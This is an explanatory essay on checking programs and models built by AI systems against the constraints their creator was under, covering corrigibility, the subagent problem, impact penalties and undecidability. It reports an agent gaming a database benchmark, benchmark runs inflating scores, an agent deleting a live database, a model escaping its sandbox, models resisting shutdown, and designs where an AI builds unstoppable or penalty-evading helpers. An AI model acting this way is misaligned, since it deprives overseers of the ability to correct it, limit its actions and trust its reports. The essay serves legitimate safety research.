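# Checking AI-made programs and models against the constraints their maker was under

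## What has to be checked, and why before the artefact runs

An AI system with a task can do the work itself, or it can write a program or train a model to do it. Having a program do the work is already common. *The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (Liu, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) puts the routine output of coding agents, which are language models that write and run software with little supervision, at 10,000 to 100,000 lines of code. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero of Google DeepMind, 2026) treats such hand-overs as delegation, in which the recipient may be a person, another AI agent or a specialist model with no notable agency. People who delegate usually forbid some ways of doing the work. If an AI accepts those limits and then builds a program or model to do the job, someone has to check whether what it built keeps to them, preferably before it runs.

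The *creator* is the AI that writes the program or trains the model, and the *artefact* is the program or model it produces. The *overseer* is the person, team or trusted software tool that decides whether the artefact may run. A *constraint on means* is a rule about how anyone may pursue a goal, whatever the result. For example, an accountant who may not forge receipts may not forge one even to save the firm. An *inherited constraint* is a constraint on means that bound the creator and should also bind the artefact. The overseer has to ensure that the artefact follows it, because a rule given to the creator does not automatically apply to what the creator builds.

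Computer security has a similar idea. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) includes *scoped delegation with attenuation* among its types of delegation, in which the delegate can use only a subset of the actions and resources open to the delegator. This suits rules such as "may not touch this machine", but it does less for rules about honesty, because a program with the correct permission to write to a log can still write falsehoods there.

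### Approval by outcome and approval by means

An overseer using *outcome-based approval* estimates what will result from running the artefact and lets it run if the expected result is good enough. An overseer using *means-based approval* rejects the artefact if it will break a rule about how it may work, however good the expected result. Most acceptance testing of software is outcome-based, in that testers run the program on some inputs, then measure and compare the results. This takes little effort and is enough for many jobs, but it covers only what somebody thought to measure.

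At the University of California, Berkeley, Liu and colleagues built Jitskit, a system in which AI agents plan, write and repeatedly revise a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a key and returns it when given that key. The measure of success was throughput, the number of operations per second, on a standard benchmark called YCSB. After about 12 rounds without progress, throughput jumped roughly sixfold. A surprised reviewer opened the code and found a pseudo-random number generator in the part that should have fetched stored data. YCSB computes each test value from the key and a small seed, and the agent's new version exploited this by storing a 16-byte seed for each key instead of the value itself, then recomputing the value at every read. The whole workload now fitted in memory, and the returned bytes were correct, so the store passed its correctness checks.

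The agent disobeyed no written instruction, because nobody had written down that a store must keep what clients send it. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, a later paper from the same group, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) find two separate faults in the case. One is a *requirement gap*, the difference between what people want and what they wrote. The other is a *model gap*, the difference between the conditions assumed in testing and the real ones. YCSB's values were predictable, but clients' values need not be. Fixing either gap would not have fixed the other. So the case is evidence that outcome-based approval is weak, but not that agents defy rules they have received.

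A better test would have caught the trick. Liu and colleagues recommend values that contain hidden randomness, and checks that restart the store to see whether the data survive. They could recommend these because a person, prompted by the size of the gain, had already investigated the means-based question of how the bytes came back. The same trick with a 10% gain would probably have gone unnoticed. Reading code has limits too. In another run the agent introduced a fault that corrupted about one read in 225 million. Liu and colleagues consider this too rare for ordinary unit tests or code review to find, but a heavier automatic test caught it.

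The database was not the only such case. In *InferenceBench* (2026), agents had to speed up a server that runs a language model, and the benchmark's integrity check rejected 11 of 180 runs because the agents had raised the score without preserving the real work. One server reported 118 million tokens (word fragments) per second. It also passed the separate quality test, with 122 correct answers out of 500, just above the threshold of 121.6.

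### An AI that runs a data centre

Suppose that an AI runs a data centre and has the task of cutting its electricity bill. The owners set four rules:

- (a) It may not contact outside machines.
- (b) It may not change any server's load by more than 5% a minute.
- (c) It may not mislead the operators.
- (d) It may not hand the work to anything free of (a) to (c).

Each of these rules restricts the means the system may use, whatever the result. Sending a message to an outside machine breaks (a) even if the bill then falls by half. Rule (c) also protects approval based on outcomes, because the operators judge results largely by what the system reports to them. Rule (d) passes the other three on to the artefact. The artefact must also be bound by (d), because otherwise it could obey (a) to (c) and still start a second program not bound by any of them.

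The set-up is close to real practice. The literature review in *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) lists energy savings of 14 to 21% from a learned controller in a working data centre, and the 40% cut in cooling energy that Google reported in 2016, which critics later faulted for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. *LC-Opt* (2025), a benchmark for trained controllers and AI agents in liquid cooling, shows that power readings can miss differences in temperature control. Two versions of one learned controller cut average cooling-tower power from 237.3 to between 217.3 and 217.6. The version that also controlled the valves kept temperatures in the ideal range 77.1% of the time, about the same as the rule-based baseline. The version without valve control did so only 64.9% of the time, although its cooling power at the servers was lower.

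Now let the creator offer three artefacts for the job: a scheduler, a control network and a language-model agent.

**The scheduler** is an ordinary 300-line program that decides which jobs run on which server. The overseer can read all of it in an afternoon. For (a) and (d), the overseer lists every statement that opens a connection or starts another program. For (b), they find every statement that sets a load and check whether a limit applies first. For (c), they compare what the program does with what it writes to the operators' log. Software can do part of this by *static analysis*, which draws conclusions about a program from its text without running it. Sometimes a fault is plain from the text. One of Jitskit's stores silently dropped data whenever a search ran past 64 slots, and a comment beside the line described the event as extremely rare. But a 300-line program usually calls libraries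 many times its size, so reading the scheduler is conclusive only if those libraries behave as the overseer assumes.

**The control network** is a neural network that takes in temperatures and loads and outputs new settings. A neural network is a long chain of multiplications and additions with simple non-linear steps in between, and the numbers it multiplies by are its *weights*. *Training* sets the weights by repeatedly running the network on examples or in a simulation, scoring the output, and shifting the weights slightly in the direction that improves the score. An overseer with *white-box access* can read the weights and the network's internal activity as well as its outputs. This information is complete, but almost nobody can use it in this form, because no particular weight corresponds to rule (b) in the way that a line of the scheduler might.

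Checking is easier because the network outputs only numbers, which a little ordinary code turns into commands. If that code cannot open a connection, (a) holds whatever the weights are. If the code caps every load change at 5%, (b) may hold too. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), in its account of live trials on the cooling of two commercial buildings, separates constraints on actions, which a controller can guarantee by construction, from constraints on future sensor readings, which it can only predict. Rule (b) is a constraint on actions as long as the controller alone sets the load. Once customers' jobs also move the load, the cap still limits the commanded change, but the load itself can only be predicted. Rule (c) raises a different problem. Training could produce a network that cools the air around the sensors while the rest of the rack runs hot, which would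 make the operators' screens misleading even though the network had reported nothing.

*Machine Learning Guided Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026) predicts that operators of very large computing sites will be reluctant to trust an opaque optimiser. One response is to translate the opaque model into one that people can read. *Interpretable Modeling of Deep Reinforcement Learning Driven Scheduling* (2024) describes fitting a decision tree, a branching series of simple questions that a person can follow, to the recorded inputs and outputs of a neural-network job scheduler. The tree scheduled about as well as the network. But the tree only helps the overseer if it runs in place of the network, because a tree fitted to samples can differ from the network on any input outside them.

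**The agent** is a language model that the creator has fine-tuned (trained further) on examples of data-centre work and given tools for running commands, writing files and messaging the operators. The overseer can read its instructions, its permissions, the fine-tuning examples and the transcripts of any trial runs. White-box access adds the weights, which in a large model number in the billions. The control network was manageable because its outlet was narrow, but the agent needs commands and prose to be useful, and it could use them to break all four rules. It can also write its own programs, which makes it a creator in turn. The overseer can still take powers away. *One question I'd ask every team building agents* (Lorica, 2026) recommends removing credentials and blocking network access over telling an agent to keep out. These measures help a great deal with (a), but they can't prevent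 the agent from sending the operators a misleading report.

The agent, and conceivably the control network too, may be a *learned optimiser*, a trained model that searches among options for those that best serve some goal. Unlike a thermostat, which reacts to the temperature, a learned optimiser compares possible moves by where they lead. The goal and the list of moves might not be written anywhere the overseer can look.

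### What a pass would mean

Before a machine can do any of the checking, the overseer has to turn a rule into a *specification*, a constraint written precisely enough for a machine to check. Lorica (2026), in *Maybe we’ve been thinking about verification backwards*, gives the example of a payment system in which money cannot disappear during a transfer. Rule (b) looks as though it were already in that form, and it isn't. If 5% means 5% of the server's capacity, taking a server from 80% load down to 20% needs 12 minutes. If it means 5% of the current load, the same change needs about 27 minutes, and an idle server can never start, since 5% of nothing is nothing. Counting by clock minutes would allow one change just before the minute turns and another just after. One version that closes these holes requires, for every server *i* and any two moments *s* and *t* no more than 60 seconds apart,

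$$|L_i(t) - L_i(s)| \le 0.05\,C_i$$

where *L* is the server's load and *C* its capacity. Nobody has a formula of this sort for (c), because whether a report misleads depends on what its readers come to believe. The overseer can specify a fragment, such as "every command appears in the log", and must judge the rest.

A check can pass an artefact that breaks the specification, which is a *missed violation*, or reject one that keeps to it, which is a *false alarm*. A *sound check* never misses a violation, though it may raise false alarms. Suppose a check passes the scheduler only if every load change goes through one approved function that enforces the limit. Provided that the function is correct and the check finds every load change, no scheduler that breaks (b) will pass. But the check will also reject a harmless scheduler that moves loads 1% at a time using its own arithmetic instead of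 the approved function. A check that rejected everything would be sound too, so a sound check is useful only if it also passes a fair share of good artefacts. A well-made ordinary test seldom rejects good work, but it can miss violations because it covers only the inputs that somebody chose. Lorica explains that a proof, by contrast, covers every input within its assumptions.

Krentsel and colleagues accept that a sound proof rules out any breach of the written requirements under the assumed conditions. But it does not close the requirement gap or the model gap, and they argue that in an open, changing world nobody can generally certify that either is closed. They make an exception for small, bounded problems such as an 8-bit adder, which has 65,536 possible pairs of inputs and one correct answer for each. The data centre is not bounded in this way, because a backup service that counts as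 an inside machine today becomes an outside one when the owners move it to a supplier.

### Why the check comes before the run

Krentsel and colleagues conclude that behaviour in actual use is the ultimate test and that everything earlier is a proxy for it. They recommend releasing software in stages, from simulation to a trial on copied traffic that affects no one, then to a few users and finally to all, with monitors running and a tested way to roll back. An overseer should want all of this, but for constraints on means it comes too late on its own. If the scheduler wastes electricity for an hour, the owners lose that electricity and restore the old version. But once it sends a message to an outside machine, it has done what (a) forbids, and restoring the old version doesn't recall the message. For this reason, Tomašev and colleagues treat reversibility as a property of the task and ask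 for stricter safeguards before acts such as deleting a database or sending an external email.

Software also acts faster than people can intervene. *The Cursor Agent That Deleted a Startup's Database in 9 Seconds* (Smith, 2026) describes a coding agent that found an access key during a routine task in April 2026 and used it to delete a company's live database and its backups. The account is a post on a programmers' community site, so it is weak evidence for the details. An automatic monitor could react within nine seconds, but it would also need a specification, written beforehand, of which acts to block.

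A wrong approval does more harm when the approved artefact is copied. Krentsel and colleagues point out that with automatic deployment, a wrongly accepted artefact can reach many users before anyone sees evidence of the fault. Copies of a trained network share the same weights, so an input that causes a violation in one data centre will usually cause one in the others.

Trial runs do not fully avoid the problem, because an artefact can do harm during a trial. In July 2026 an OpenAI model taking a cybersecurity test broke out of its isolated environment, reached the internet and entered the production systems of the AI company Hugging Face, looking for the test's reference solutions. Krentsel and colleagues trace this partly to a task that rewarded obtaining the solutions without stating that they had to come from inside the environment. The test had in effect left out rule (a). Reading an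 artefact's code, permissions or weights does not carry this risk.

An approval also covers only the version the overseer checked. One $79 Jitskit run went through 50 rounds of revision in under 12 hours, about one every 15 minutes. A reviewer who needs an afternoon to check 300 lines cannot keep up, so a machine must be able to repeat at least part of the check.

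## Arguments that a constraint can stop at the creator

The data-centre owners have to state rule (d), which forbids handing the work to anything not bound by the other rules, because (a) to (c) do not imply it. Suppose the AI picks whichever act has the largest expected saving, and rule (a) excludes every act in which the AI itself contacts an outside machine. It could write a scheduler that uses only inside data and saves 10% of the bill, or one that fetches hourly price forecasts from an outside server and saves 12%. The AI contacts no outside machine while writing either program, so rule (a) allows both and the AI picks the second. It treats the scheduler's later messages only as consequences of its act, and they add two percentage points to the saving. The AI can therefore choose this scheduler without breaking rules (a) to (c) or wanting to escape them.

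Widening rule (a) to cover everyone would cause a different problem, because it would give the AI a new goal. An AI told to minimise outside contact by anyone might cut off the operators' own connection. An inherited constraint therefore has to apply only to the AI and whatever it builds.

### The successor condition

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) states this requirement for obedience to a shutdown button. It calls an AI *corrigible* if it cooperates when its programmers try to correct it or turn it off. A corrigible agent should shut down when somebody presses the button, have no reason to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise get on with its task. It should also build other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too, which is the *successor condition*.

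They then tested a design called utility indifference. The agent takes an action $a_1$, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. One function, $U_N$, scores the ordinary task, and another, $U_S$, scores how well everything shuts down. The agent maximises

$$U=\begin{cases}U_N & \text{if nobody presses}\\ U_S+f(a_1) & \text{if somebody presses}\end{cases}$$

$$f(a_1)=\mathbb{E}[U_N\mid \text{no press};\,a_1]-\mathbb{E}[U_S\mid \text{press};\,a_1]$$

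The correction *f* makes the agent expect the same total either way, which removes the simplest reasons to fight over the button. Soares and colleagues then imagine this agent writing the software for heavy machinery on a construction project. With invented numbers, its choice looks like this:

| | Machines stop on command | Machines ignore the command |
|---|---|---|
| Task score if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
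| Shutdown score if somebody presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction *f* | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if somebody presses | 99 | 100 |

The shutdown score is 1,000 lower if the agent builds machines that nobody can stop, but *f* adds the full 1,000 back. The agent then compares 100 for building machines that ignore the button with 99 for the alternative, so it builds them. Soares and colleagues prove that it makes the same choice however small the gain and however large the harm.

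The proof covers only this design. The paper mentions another version of indifference that avoids the failure but makes the agent act on false beliefs and take bad gambles. Still, the example shows that fixing an agent's attitude towards its own shutdown button doesn't necessarily fix the machines it builds. The paper also leaves open how much an agent should sacrifice to keep its successors stoppable. An agent that put this above everything else might use up its resources repeatedly checking that it could still shut down.

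### What counts as a helper

One obvious fix is to forbid the AI from building any unconstrained helper. Stuart Armstrong, a co-author of *Corrigibility*, doubts that anyone can define "helper" well enough. He uses the word *subagent* for whatever an AI creates to carry out its task. *The subagent problem is really hard* describes an AI with a limited number of computer cycles that uses some of them to create a subagent with no limit. It also describes an AI confined to a box that plans an unboxed copy of itself without leaving. Armstrong then asks whether a corporation, an employee, or a thousand pieces of code on different computers that occasionally communicate would count as a subagent.

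In the data centre example, the AI could set the night's timetable by hand at noon, or write a ten-line program that carries out the same timetable. The servers would do the same things either way. So a definition that covers only the program is arbitrary, but one that also covers the timetable would cover almost every act with a lasting effect.

*Tackling the subagent problem* (Armstrong, 2016) adds that a flawed definition of a subagent gives the AI an incentive to build something just outside that definition. Suppose the designers try to rule out subagents by requiring that the AI have little influence once it stops running. The AI then has a reason to build powerful subagents that carefully undo their earlier influence if anyone destroys the AI.

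Armstrong also tries to define subagents by how much information they process. In his example, an AI wants a paperclip that lies behind one of 100 doors, and it must send a robot because it will be asleep when someone announces the right door. A robot that picks at random succeeds 1% of the time, and one that listens to the announcement always succeeds. The difference in success rate might measure how much of an agent the robot is. Armstrong expects the idea to fail without something more, and his example of a robot that meets a guard suggests why. The robot could talk its way past or set off a neutron bomb. Using the bomb takes much less information processing, so a robot that did so would count as less of an agent despite being deadlier.

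These difficulties mostly affect rules written into the creator's own goal. An overseer who reviews every program the creator hands over doesn't have to decide which of them are agents, but the creator must not be able to bypass the review. Armstrong's list of remedies includes restricting an AI's outputs to a fixed set.

### A penalty that a helper escapes

Armstrong's list also includes methods that limit the AI's total effect on the world without defining subagents. One of these, attainable utility preservation, penalizes the AI for gaining power, measured by how well it could achieve some test goal if it tried. An example on a small grid shows how the AI can use a helper to avoid the penalty.

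A robot earns a reward once any robot presses a blue button, and the reward shrinks by 10% with every turn that passes. The test goal is to press a red button. The robot's power in state *s* is $V_A(s)=0.9^{d(s)}$, where *d* is its distance from the red button in moves. It starts eight moves away, so its power is 0.430. The penalty at turn *t* is

$$D_t=\max\bigl(0,\;V_A(s_t)-V_A(s'_t)\bigr)$$

where $s_t$ is the actual state and $s'_t$ is the state if the robot had done nothing since the start. A short corridor leads to the blue button in nine moves, but it passes within one move of the red button. Over the first seven moves the penalty climbs from 0.048 to 0.470, and then a one-way door puts the red button out of reach. A long corridor takes 28 moves and never comes closer to the red button than eight. The robot could also spend five turns assembling a helper and send it down the short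 corridor.

| Plan | Turns | Reward | Total penalty | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot takes the short corridor | 9 | 0.387 | 1.682 | −1.295 |
| Robot takes the long corridor | 28 | 0.052 | 0 | 0.052 |
| Robot builds a helper | 14 | 0.229 | 0 | 0.229 |

The robot that builds a helper never moves. Its measured power stays at 0.430 and it incurs no penalty, although the helper passes right beside the red button. This works only if the robot builds the helper to ignore the robot's orders and never press red. If the helper obeyed orders, the robot could have it press the red button, and the robot's measured power would rise to 0.9. So this penalty gives the creator a reason to build helpers that it can't command.

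Another common version of the penalty leaves the helper even freer. It compares each state with the one that would have followed if the robot had idled for that single turn. Once the helper is running, the robot idles, so the two states are identical and the penalty is zero. The robot could therefore be penalized only while building the helper, and it avoids this by programming the helper to wait for two turns and to stay out of the way if the robot itself heads for the red button. After that, the helper can do anything, including pressing the red button, without a penalty.

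Adding the helper's power to the formula would require a way to identify the helper, which brings back the problem of definition. It would also require a fact about what the helper could have done instead, and there is no such fact if the helper is a boulder that the robot set rolling. Penalizing lost power as well as gained power works better in some layouts. For example, if the robot has to give its own legs to the helper, the robot's power drops from 0.430 to zero unless the helper obeys it. The grid proves that the loophole exists, but finding one in a real setting, with many test goals at once, would be harder.

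### Copies

A more hopeful reply is that software is easy to copy. An AI that needs help can duplicate its own weights, and the copy will have the same dispositions. To get a helper without those dispositions, it would have to train one, and it could not be sure that the new model would share its goals. People can also watch for training runs more easily than for every possible kind of misconduct.

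This works for constraints that training has built into the weights. Constraints that exist only as instructions can be lost while the weights stay the same, which *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) calls constraint drift. A developer quoted in *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) described several thousand sub-agents that forgot their instructions and deleted a user's home directory. Copies that each stay within a limit can also exceed it together. If two copies of the data-centre AI each raise the same server's load by 4% in a minute, the load rises by 8%, more than the 5% that rule (b) allows.

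More importantly, a creator often has good reasons to build something other than a copy. The scheduler is useful because it is small and predictable and needs little compute, and the control network because it reacts quickly. Neither is a copy of the AI that made it. The fine-tuned agent may start as one, but fine-tuning changes its weights. The difficulty of training also weakens the reply. A creator that can't reliably train its own preferences into a new network can't reliably train in a constraint either, and training may produce a learned optimiser that nobody intended.

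### Writing the condition into the goal

Two recent frameworks make safe successors part of what the agent pursues. Hudson (2025), in *Corrigibility Transformation*, starts by giving the agent a free way to refuse any change to its goal. The agent then receives the reward it would expect if it refused, plus a small bonus for accepting, so it does the task as before and accepts the change. For successors, Hudson adds a penalty:

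$$R_P(s,a)=Q(s,a)-\delta_P\cdot\mathbb{1}[a\in \mathcal{A}_{NRC}],\qquad \delta_P>\max Q-\min Q$$

Here *Q* is the value of an act under the original goal, and $\mathcal{A}_{NRC}$ is the set of forbidden acts, those that create an agent with an incentive to resist correction or to build others that do. If values run from 0 to 100, a penalty of 101 lowers the best forbidden act to −1, below the worst permitted one. Hudson proves that the resulting agent meets the successor condition without losing performance as long as nobody requests a change. But the proof measures performance after subtracting the penalty. If the best permitted act is worth 90 and the best forbidden one 100, the owners still lose 10 under the original goal.

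Soares and colleagues had rejected penalties of this kind a decade earlier, because they give the agent a reason to search for acts that the definition misses. Hudson avoids this objection by assuming in the proof that the set of forbidden acts is known. Hudson leaves a full definition of which acts create agents outside the paper's scope, and for the short term suggests counting acts that train a neural network on an incorrigible goal. That would miss the scheduler, which involves no training. It could also miss a network that learned a different goal from the one it was trained on, a possibility Hudson gives as a reason for wanting corrigible agents. The experiments support the basic method. For instance, three language models disabled a monitor 1% of the time when prompts gave them the transformed goal, down from 73%. The experiments test only whether agents accept correction themselves,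 so the claim about successors rests on the theorem.

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025), Aran Nayebi of Carnegie Mellon University gives an agent five ranked aims: to defer to a human, keep the off-switch usable, tell the truth, avoid irreversible effects and, last, do the task. The aims are weighted so that success at the task can't make up for a breach of the other four. Creating another agent is an explicit act called *spawn*, and every spawned agent must meet the same safety conditions as its creator because Nayebi defines *spawn* to pass on the creator's aims. The theorem therefore assumes inheritance, and Nayebi works out what follows if the aims or the planning contain errors.

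Over *T* rounds, the chance that the agent acts without approval, lies or does something irreversible is at most

$$\varepsilon\,C\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^{-t}$$

where *ε* combines the errors in the learned aims and in planning, *C* shrinks as the safety margins widen, and *γ* is the discount factor, the weight of the next round's reward relative to this one's. The bound is proportional to the error, but it grows exponentially with the number of rounds. The appendix also shows that weights alone can provide the required margins only if *γ* is below one third at best. Above that, designers have to cap the rewards. Take *γ* = 0.3, *C* = 1 and an error of one in a million. The bound is about 0.02% for 5 rounds and 7% for 10, and from 13 rounds onwards it exceeds 100% and guarantees nothing. The true failure rate could be much lower.

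Nayebi's shorter version, published in February 2026, describes the results as not being a ready-made solution for current language models. It also treats separately the case in which an attacker overwrites the inherited aims, where the theorem no longer applies and the overseer has to check an arbitrary program.

### From possibility to frequency

Under both frameworks, the overseer still has to inspect the artefact. Hudson's penalty works only if someone can tell which artefacts would resist correction, and Nayebi's theorem applies only if the new agent actually received the aims. A creator's own good conduct can't establish either point, so the owners have to explicitly require that the creator's constraints carry over to what it makes, and then check that they did.

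The owners can't learn from these arguments how often a creator would drop a constraint. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, makes a related criticism of arguments that AI systems will resist shutdown, although he leaves the successor condition aside. Even if staying switched on would serve one of an agent's goals, the agent may have other goals, such as respecting human preferences, that weigh against it. Similarly, a data-centre AI that also cared whether its scheduler followed rule (a) might well choose the scheduler that saves 10%.

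Thorstad's main empirical example shows how much resistance to shutdown can vary. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave 13 models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted 88% to 95% of the time. A prompt telling them to comply with shutdown requests cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. None of the models had to build a successor, so the study doesn't measure how often constraints are lost between creator and artefact.

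## Theorems about checking programs

No tool can correctly determine, for every program, whether the program's text allows it to break rule (a), the ban on contacting outside machines. This follows from a theorem that the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953. Several papers conclude from such results that nobody can verify whether an advanced AI will behave as intended, but that doesn't follow for an overseer who is free to reject programs.

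### Rice's theorem

The proof starts from the *halting problem*, the question of whether a given program ever stops on a given input. If a program D always answered this question correctly, someone could write a program G that takes any program's text and uses D to find out whether that program stops when its input is its own text. G then loops forever if D's answer is "stops", and it stops if D's answer is "loops". When G runs on its own text, it does the opposite of what D answered, so D is wrong about G and therefore cannot exist.

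Next, take any program M and any input w, and build this artefact:

1. Run M on w in a simulation that cannot reach the network.
2. Contact an outside machine.

The artefact reaches step 2 only if M stops on w, so it breaks rule (a) exactly when M stops. A tool that always correctly determined whether an artefact breaks rule (a) would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) uses the same construction, with an act that harms humans as step 2.

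Rice's theorem extends this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. If a program that runs forever without doing anything lacks the property, step 2 becomes "behave like some program that has it", and if the idle program has the property, step 2 becomes "behave like some program that lacks it". Strictly, Rice's theorem concerns the outputs a program computes from its inputs. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) proves the matching result for visible actions such as contacting a machine. Neither result covers properties of the program's text, such as whether it contains the word "connect", which a simple text search can determine.

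A program can be hard to check without being a paradox like G. *A Constructive Proof of Rice's Theorem and the Halting Problem* (2026) avoids self-reference by starting from the problem of deciding whether a polynomial equation has whole-number solutions, which no program can solve in general. The proof also has a machine-checked version. Pérez-Acle gives a simpler example, a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden act if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. This program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true. No counterexample exists below 4 × 10¹⁸, so the program passes every practical test, but nobody can certify it as safe without proving the conjecture.

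It is easier to show that a program breaks rule (a) than to show that it never will. Running a program for long enough will reveal any contact with an outside machine, but no amount of running can rule out contact, because the next step might be the first violation. Kang and Kim (2026), in *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*, consider a system in which an AI proposes attacks on a program, a checker tries each one, and the system reports "no violation" when its budget runs out. They prove that this report is wrong for infinitely many unsafe programs, however good the AI is at choosing attacks. A better AI finds more violations within the same budget, but establishing that there are none requires a proof.

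### From all programs to one program

Alfonseca and colleagues conclude that containing a superintelligence is impossible in principle. They acknowledge that people verify restricted classes of programs, for instance in train scheduling, but consider this useless for a superintelligence, which would run on a fully general programming language and take the state of the world as its input. In *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution*, Hernández-Espinosa, Abrahão and colleagues (2026) also argue from the theorems of Gödel and Turing that any sufficiently expressive AI will behave in undecidable ways. Gumbau Mezquita (2026) goes furthest. In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, he argues that no method can certify a general AI infallibly, completely and in reasonable time, and that the same obstacle arises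 if the AI modifies itself or another AI supervises it.

The important word is "completely". A complete check passes every safe program, and an overseer has no duty to do that. Pérez-Acle states the alternative precisely. Let *P* be the set of programs that keep the rule, *O* the programs that the overseer is obliged to approve, and *A* those that the check passes. The overseer needs

$$O\subseteq A\subseteq P$$

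The second part, *A* ⊆ *P*, makes the check sound. Rice's theorem rules out a check that always answers and has *A* equal to *P*, but if *O* is smaller than *P*, there may be plenty of room for *A* between them. Suppose the owners promise to approve any scheduler that contains no statement for opening connections and calls only libraries that contain none. A short tool can decide this, and every program it passes obeys rule (a), provided that nothing else on the machine can open a connection for the program. Gumbau Mezquita notes that Rice's theorem leaves properties of a program's text decidable, but sets them aside because safety concerns what a system does. The overseer can still use a property of the text if it guarantees the required behaviour.

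A 300-line scheduler can be easy to check even if it is written in a general programming language that can also express Goldbach's conjecture. A superintelligent creator's work can be checked too, as long as the creator has to submit an artefact simple enough to check. The argument of Alfonseca and colleagues is stronger when the artefact is itself a general AI, because the overseer may then have no checkable substitute that does the same job. Großmann (2026) takes a similar position in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*. He uses undecidability to argue against general guarantees for AI in open-ended use, but grants that worst-case results do not make every restricted system hard to verify.

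Pérez-Acle proves that every sound check for rule (a) rejects infinitely many safe programs, and shows how to write one of them. The program searches for evidence that the check would accept as proof of its safety, and performs the forbidden act if it finds any. A sound check can never accept such evidence, so the program searches forever and never performs the act. Four such programs, each written against a different simple checker, behaved this way for 100,000 steps. An overseer loses nothing by rejecting a program that does no useful work, but the theorem does not establish how many useful programs a sound check would also reject.

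The fact that real computers are finite helps little. A tool could in principle try every state of a finite machine, but 100 bits of memory allow about 1.3 × 10³⁰ states. Pérez-Acle also considers whether a program breaks a rule within its first *T* steps. Running it for *T* steps settles this, and no checker that is right about every program can be much faster in the worst case. A program can run the checker on its own text and then do the opposite of the verdict, so any verdict that arrives early enough for the program to act on it within *T* steps is wrong. In a simulation with eight checkers, only the one that ran the program for the full time correctly judged the program written to contradict it. The other seven were wrong at every deadline from 8 to 1,024 steps. A faster checker can still be sound, but it has to leave some programs undecided and reject them.

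Such opponents are rare among random programs. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million programs of 4 to 24 instructions, of which 1.6% were unsafe. An eight-step test missed 30.2% of the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, and a 128-step test missed none at any length. But this gives an overseer little reassurance about testing a creator's work, because a creator that wants to hide a violation can delay it past any fixed test, and even an honest creator does not write random programs. A sound check, by contrast, rejects a program written to defeat it.

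### How a sound analysis checks the scheduler

*Abstract interpretation*, a method that Patrick and Radhia Cousot introduced in 1977, lets a tool analyze every run of a program at once. The tool steps through the code using descriptions that each cover many possible values. In *interval analysis*, each variable is described by a lower and an upper bound. The analysis is sound because the interval must include every value the variable can take, though it may also include values that never occur.

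Take rule (b), which limits changes in a server's load to 5% of its capacity within any 60 seconds. Suppose that a trusted timer wakes the scheduler every 61 seconds, that the scheduler alone sets the load, and that it changes each load once per wake-up. At most one change can then fall between two moments 60 seconds apart, so the tool only has to prove that every change lies between −5 and 5 percentage points. At each wake-up the scheduler reads a target between 0 and 100 and runs these lines:

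```
1  gap  = target - load
2  step = gap / 4
3  if step > 5:   step = 5
4  if step < -5:  step = -5
5  load = load + step
```

The tool starts with a load between 0 and 100. Subtracting one number in that range from another gives a gap between −100 and 100, and dividing by four gives a step between −25 and 25. On line 3, a step above 5 becomes 5, and any other step stays between −25 and 5. The smallest interval that covers both cases runs from −25 to 5. Line 4 raises the lower end to −5 in the same way, so the step now satisfies rule (b).

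That covers only the first wake-up. After line 5 the tool computes a load between −5 and 105. The real load always stays between 0 and 100, but the tool doesn't track that each step moves towards the target. Starting the next wake-up from this interval gives −10 to 110, then −15 to 115, and so on forever. The tool therefore uses *widening*: if a bound keeps growing after a few rounds, the tool replaces it with infinity and tries again.

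| After | First wake-up | Every wake-up |
|---|---|---|
| Start: load | 0 to 100 | any number |
| Line 1: gap | −100 to 100 | any number |
| Line 2: step | −25 to 25 | any number |
| Line 3: step | −25 to 5 | 5 or less |
| Line 4: step | −5 to 5 | −5 to 5 |
| Line 5: load | −5 to 105 | any number |

Another round would not change the last column, so that column holds for every wake-up. The tool has proved in a fraction of a second that the step never breaks rule (b), which no amount of testing could establish.

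The proof assumes ideal numbers. On most computers, a faulty sensor reading can produce a special value called "not a number", which is neither above 5 nor below −5 and so passes through lines 3 and 4 unchanged. A sound tool for real hardware must account for this value, and would reject the scheduler until the creator added a line to catch it.

Now consider a second scheduler, which only ever raises loads, so that its gap always lies between 0 and 100. It replaces lines 2 to 4 with one formula:

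$$\text{step}=\frac{\text{gap}\times(110-\text{gap})}{720}$$

The largest possible step occurs at a gap of 55 and is 55 × 55 / 720, about 4.2, so the program is harmless. Interval analysis still rejects it, because it bounds the two factors separately even though they can't both be large at once. The gap is at most 100 and 110 minus the gap is at most 110, so the analysis computes a step of up to 100 × 110 / 720, about 15.3.

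The overseer could use a more precise tool. If the tool splits the gap into ten intervals of width 10 and analyses each one separately, the highest upper bound comes from gaps between 50 and 60. It is 60 × 60 / 720, which is exactly 5, so the program passes. Each refinement takes more computing time, and by Rice's theorem no series of refinements will make the tool accept every safe program. It is often easier for the creator to add lines 3 and 4 to the second scheduler. These lines never take effect, but they make the program pass. An overseer can therefore refuse to analyse clever code and tell the creator to write code that the tool can verify.

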